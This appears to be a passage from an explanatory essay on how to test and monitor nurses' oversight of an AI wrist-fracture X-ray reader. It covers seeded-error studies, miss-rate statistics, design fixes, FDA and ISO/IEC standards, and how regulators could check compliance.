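Suppose nurses accept 1 per cent of wrong outputs. Their chance of catching all of 299 seeded errors is 0.99 to the power of 299, or just under 5 per cent. A company that plants about 300 errors and sees no misses can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the miss rate is below 1 per cent. If the nurses miss one, the company needs about 470 errors in total to support the same claim.

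If users miss none of the seeded errors, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 3 divided by the number of seeded errors. Usability tests of medical devices often involve around 15 people from each group of users. If each of the 15 meets one seeded error and catches it, the miss rate could still be as high as 18 per cent (the approximation gives 20 because it is less exact for small samples). A test of this size may be enough to find a confusing button, but even a perfect result is weak evidence that oversight works.

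The wrist reader's limit for m is 26 per cent, so its miss rate does not need to be below 1 per cent. If nurses accepted 30 of 300 seeded errors, the plausible range for m would be roughly 7 to 14 per cent, well below the limit.

These calculations treat each seeded error as a separate piece of evidence, which is reasonable only if the errors are spread over many nurses. Ten nurses who each see 30 errors provide much less information than 300 nurses who see one each, because a careless nurse will tend to miss several. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (k − 1)·ρ, where k is the number of errors per nurse and ρ measures how alike one nurse's results are. If ρ is 0.1, 300 errors shown to ten nurses provide only as much information as about 77 independent errors. With 75 nurses and four errors each, the equivalent is about 230. FDA's draft makes the same point about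 repeated measurements on one patient, where an analysis that ignores the repetition produces confidence intervals that are too narrow. The company also needs many different X-rays, or it will learn only how nurses handle a few mistakes.

### Change the design, then test again

If the first test finds that nurses accept half of the wrong outputs, the final error rate is 2.96 per cent and the wrist reader fails.

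The company first has to find out why the nurses missed the errors. Gaube and colleagues divide monitoring into having the right information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly, and each suggests a different fix. If the X-ray was too small on the screen, the nurse never had the information. If the nurse looked only where the software had drawn a box, the information was there but went unnoticed. A nurse who saw a faint line and took it for normal bone needed help interpreting the image. If a nurse suspected a fracture but could not reach anyone to confirm it, the problem was with intervention, and a better picture would not solve it.

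The hierarchy of controls then gives the order in which to try the repairs.

To make the design itself safer, the company could improve the AI on the fractures it tends to miss. It could also change the procedure so that everyone with a tender bone gets a splint and a second X-ray, whatever the AI reports. A mistaken "no fracture" would then do much less harm. IMDRF also recommends considering whether a device needs an AI model at all, since simpler rules might be enough.

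As a safeguard, the software could check the patient's name and age and refuse to analyse a child's X-ray. When the nurse and the AI disagree, the software could send the X-ray to an on-call radiologist before the patient leaves. This referral would catch errors the nurse is unsure about, but not those the nurse accepts without hesitation.

If errors still get through, a line on the screen could remind nurses that the AI misses some fractures. According to FDA's draft, however, disclosing a significant risk may not be an adequate control by itself, and explanations and visual aids can mislead users unless the company has tested them.

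The company then tests the new version with different nurses and different X-rays, because the first group may remember the answers. It must measure both m and r again. Suppose a stern warning cuts m, the share of wrong outputs that nurses accept, from 50 to 10 per cent, but makes nurses so suspicious that r, the share of right outputs they spoil, rises from 1 to 3 per cent. The final error rate then rises from 2.96 to 3.28 per cent, which a company that measured only over-reliance would miss. If r stays at 1 per cent, the same fall in m brings the error rate down to 1.36 per cent, and the wrist reader meets its target.

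### Monitor after sale and after each update

According to IMDRF, over-reliance and similar risks may develop gradually and remain undetectable in testing or early use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found that the studies it covered had not systematically examined deskilling over time.

Monitoring the wrist reader is fairly easy because a radiologist reads the X-ray the next day. Once the radiologist's report arrives, the company can tell whether the AI and the nurse were each right, and which of them changed the answer. It can then recalculate e, m and r every month. The radiologist should read the X-ray without seeing the earlier answers, since they could influence that reading too.

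Disagreements between nurse and AI give an earlier but more ambiguous signal. Nurses should overrule the AI about 46 times in 1,000 X-rays if m is 10 per cent, and about 30 times if m is 50 per cent. A fall from 46 to 30 could therefore mean that nurses have stopped checking or that the AI has become more accurate. The company needs the radiologist's reports to tell which. It should also record how many nurses have stopped opening the software, because a unit that ignores the AI produces no disagreements.

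Updates need particular care, even when the user interface stays the same. Suppose a new version lowers the AI's error rate from 4 to 3 per cent by eliminating the obvious mistakes. The remaining errors are subtle, and nurses accept half of them, whereas they accepted a tenth of the old version's errors. The final error rate rises from 1.36 to 2.47 per cent, so more patients get the wrong treatment even though the AI has improved.

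FDA's current guidance might not reveal this problem before a product is sold. In May 2026 the agency finalised its advice on what evidence about users manufacturers should submit, and it began applying the advice on 1 August. FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), a transcript of a public meeting about the advice, gives the example of software that detects growths in the gut. If the manufacturer improves the detection algorithm but doesn't change the interface, it needs to submit only a conclusion and a short summary about users.

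The agency's presenters partly answered this criticism by stressing that the guidance determines what a manufacturer submits, not how much testing it does, and that companies should keep their records either way. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, thinks inspectors may look at those records more closely. But an inspection can come long after the update has reached patients. If an AI product depends on a human reviewer, its manufacturer would do better to treat any change in the AI's pattern of errors as a change for the user.

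FDA also allows manufacturers to agree a plan for changes to an AI device in advance, so they don't need a new authorisation for each change. National Law Review dates the final guidance on these plans to August 2025. In the wrist reader's plan, the manufacturer could commit to running a small test with seeded errors before every update.

### What existing standards contribute

Much of this procedure comes from standards that manufacturers already use. ISO 14971, on risk management for medical devices, provides the framework. Under it, the manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, reduces them following the hierarchy of controls, and keeps collecting information after sale. The manufacturer must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, whether deliberate or not.

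IEC 62366-1, on usability engineering, covers the part of the assessment that involves users. The manufacturer describes the users and settings, identifies situations in which a use error could cause harm, tests early versions to improve the design, and then evaluates the finished interface. The standard addresses correct use and use errors, but not the control of risks from "abnormal use", such as deliberately violating the instructions. A nurse who means to check each X-ray but overlooks a break has made a use error, but one who stops checking because the queue is long might count as an abnormal user. A manufacturer could use that label to exclude the most likely failure from its usability tests. It should still deal with the failure under ISO 14971, because such behaviour is easy to predict.

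*Examining human-AI interaction in real-world healthcare beyond the laboratory* criticises the usability standard for concentrating on laboratory settings, and notes that most principles for developing medical devices predate medical AI. Ordinary usability testing also can't show whether users would catch an error unless the test includes wrong outputs. If the AI is always right in the test, a nurse can pass every task by opening the wrist reader, finding the result and recording a decision.

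ISO 21448 is a car industry standard for hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. The system may be unable to handle a situation, or the driver may misuse it in a foreseeable way. Tesla's Autopilot crashes at junctions with cross traffic are good examples. Developers sort situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, then try to reduce the hazards in both known and unknown situations. The standard doesn't apply to the wrist reader, but the company could use its method to search for difficult X-rays, such as those of patients with metal plates from old operations.

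In the United States, the FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) covers how to design and test for users, while the 2026 guidance covers what to submit. A new device with critical tasks will often need a full report with test results. Lenz explains that the final version lets a manufacturer argue that it need not submit a test, based on the interface's history, its simplicity and the existing risk controls. For a modified device, Al-Faruque's *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance* (2026) quotes the agency as wanting "objective evidence that the risk controls remain effective". When the main control is a nurse, the obvious evidence is the nurse's current miss rate. None of this guidance is binding, according to the Federal Register's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2026),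 and manufacturers can use another approach that satisfies the law.

FDA's guidance specifically on AI is less settled. The agency said in April 2026 that it planned to finalise its 2025 draft, according to MedTech Dive. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. An August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices proposes a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on how doctors train, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The AI would take benchmark tests, and its performance would then have to be confirmed in clinical use. The paper is not policy. If the assessment covers only the AI, it will measure e, and somebody will still have to measure m and r.

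FDA now gives less consideration to the reviewer when it regulates software that supports doctors' decisions. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) explains that the agency's January guidance on this software dropped its discussion of automation bias and of decisions under time pressure. Both had previously affected whether the software counted as a medical device. The wrist reader is still a device because it analyses a medical image, but software that works from written notes may now avoid the device rules more easily, even if doctors have little time to question it.

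### How a regulator could check

The EU requires effective oversight, which raises the question of how a company can show that it complies. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two extremes. An auditor could check a list of items, such as whether the overseer has had training, knows about over-reliance and has a stop button. Or the company could run studies in which overseers monitor the system for a set time, and measure whether they detect and correct its errors.

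A checklist costs little and can reveal a missing stop button in minutes, but the wrist reader could pass every item while nurses accept half of its mistakes. Studies can measure how often users catch mistakes, but they require money and expertise, and a result from one hospital may not hold in another. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, with a study where the checklist is inconclusive.

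Requiring a study only for some products is a sensible way to save money, but the requirement should depend on whether the product's safety relies on the reviewer, not on whether the checklist is unclear. Oversight can be ineffective even when the checklist is clear. The formula can be used to identify the products that need a study. If e and r are both 1 per cent, the final error rate stays just below the 2 per cent target even if nurses accept every wrong output, so a checklist and routine monitoring might be enough. If e rises to 4 per cent, the product meets the target only if nurses catch most of the errors, so the company should have to show that they do.

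Some oversight duties, such as checking that a shortlist of job applicants is fair, are harder to test because they have no equivalent of the later scan that usually shows whether a wrist was broken. Langer and colleagues note that fairness has several definitions and that a system can't satisfy them all at once. They also warn that, without concrete standards, a company can defend almost any arrangement in hindsight. A company has less room to do this if it sets the target before the test, and a regulator could ask to see the dated plan.

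### Cost, artificial conditions and rare failures

Langer and colleagues worry that small companies will struggle to pay for such studies. The studies do cost money, but less than the figure of 300 errors suggests. If 75 nurses each read 20 X-rays, including four with seeded errors, and spend three minutes on each X-ray, the test covers 300 errors and takes 75 hours of nurses' time. Recruitment and analysis add to the cost.

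A bad design also fails quickly. If nurses accept 10 of the first 20 seeded errors, m is very probably above 26 per cent, and the company can stop the test and repair the product. A product can also pass with fewer than 300 errors. If nurses accepted 4 of 40, the upper end of the plausible range would be about 24 per cent, just inside the limit. The company can therefore start with a small test and run a large one only when the result is close or an accepted error could be very serious. Leaving oversight untested can also harm patients. The two versions of the wrist reader differ by 160 wrongly treated patients for every 10,000 X-rays.

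Artificial conditions are a more serious objection. Seeing so many errors, as in the experiments with doctors, or knowing that someone is watching may make nurses unusually alert, so the measured m may be too low. The company can estimate part of this effect by varying the share of wrong outputs. If nurses accept 10 per cent of errors when one output in five is wrong, and 25 per cent when one in 25 is, the lower figure is not a safe guide to ordinary work. The test with one error in 25 requires about 1,000 X-rays to include 40 errors, so it will be less precise.

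The comparison between two designs is more trustworthy than either absolute figure, because the conditions are equally artificial for both. After sale, the radiologist's reports can show whether the test results were too optimistic. Units could also include an occasional X-ray of an invented patient in normal work and tell the nurse the answer straight away. They would need to tell staff about this beforehand and make sure no real patient waits longer because of it.

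Rare failures are the hardest to deal with. The company can plant errors instead of waiting years for the software to show the wrong patient's X-ray. But to establish that nurses miss fewer than one in a thousand of these errors, it would have to plant about 3,000 without a single miss, and no study is likely to produce that result. If a failure is so serious that one miss in a thousand is too many, the company should not rely on a person to catch it. For the wrong patient's X-ray, the software can compare the name on the image with the name on the record and stop if they differ.

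The company cannot plant failures that nobody has thought of. A clean record is only limited reassurance, since 10,000 uses without such a failure are compatible with a rate as high as about 3 in 10,000. The best protection is a check that works whatever the cause. The radiologist who reads each X-ray the next working day can find a missed fracture without knowing how the software went wrong, and that is soon enough for most wrist fractures.
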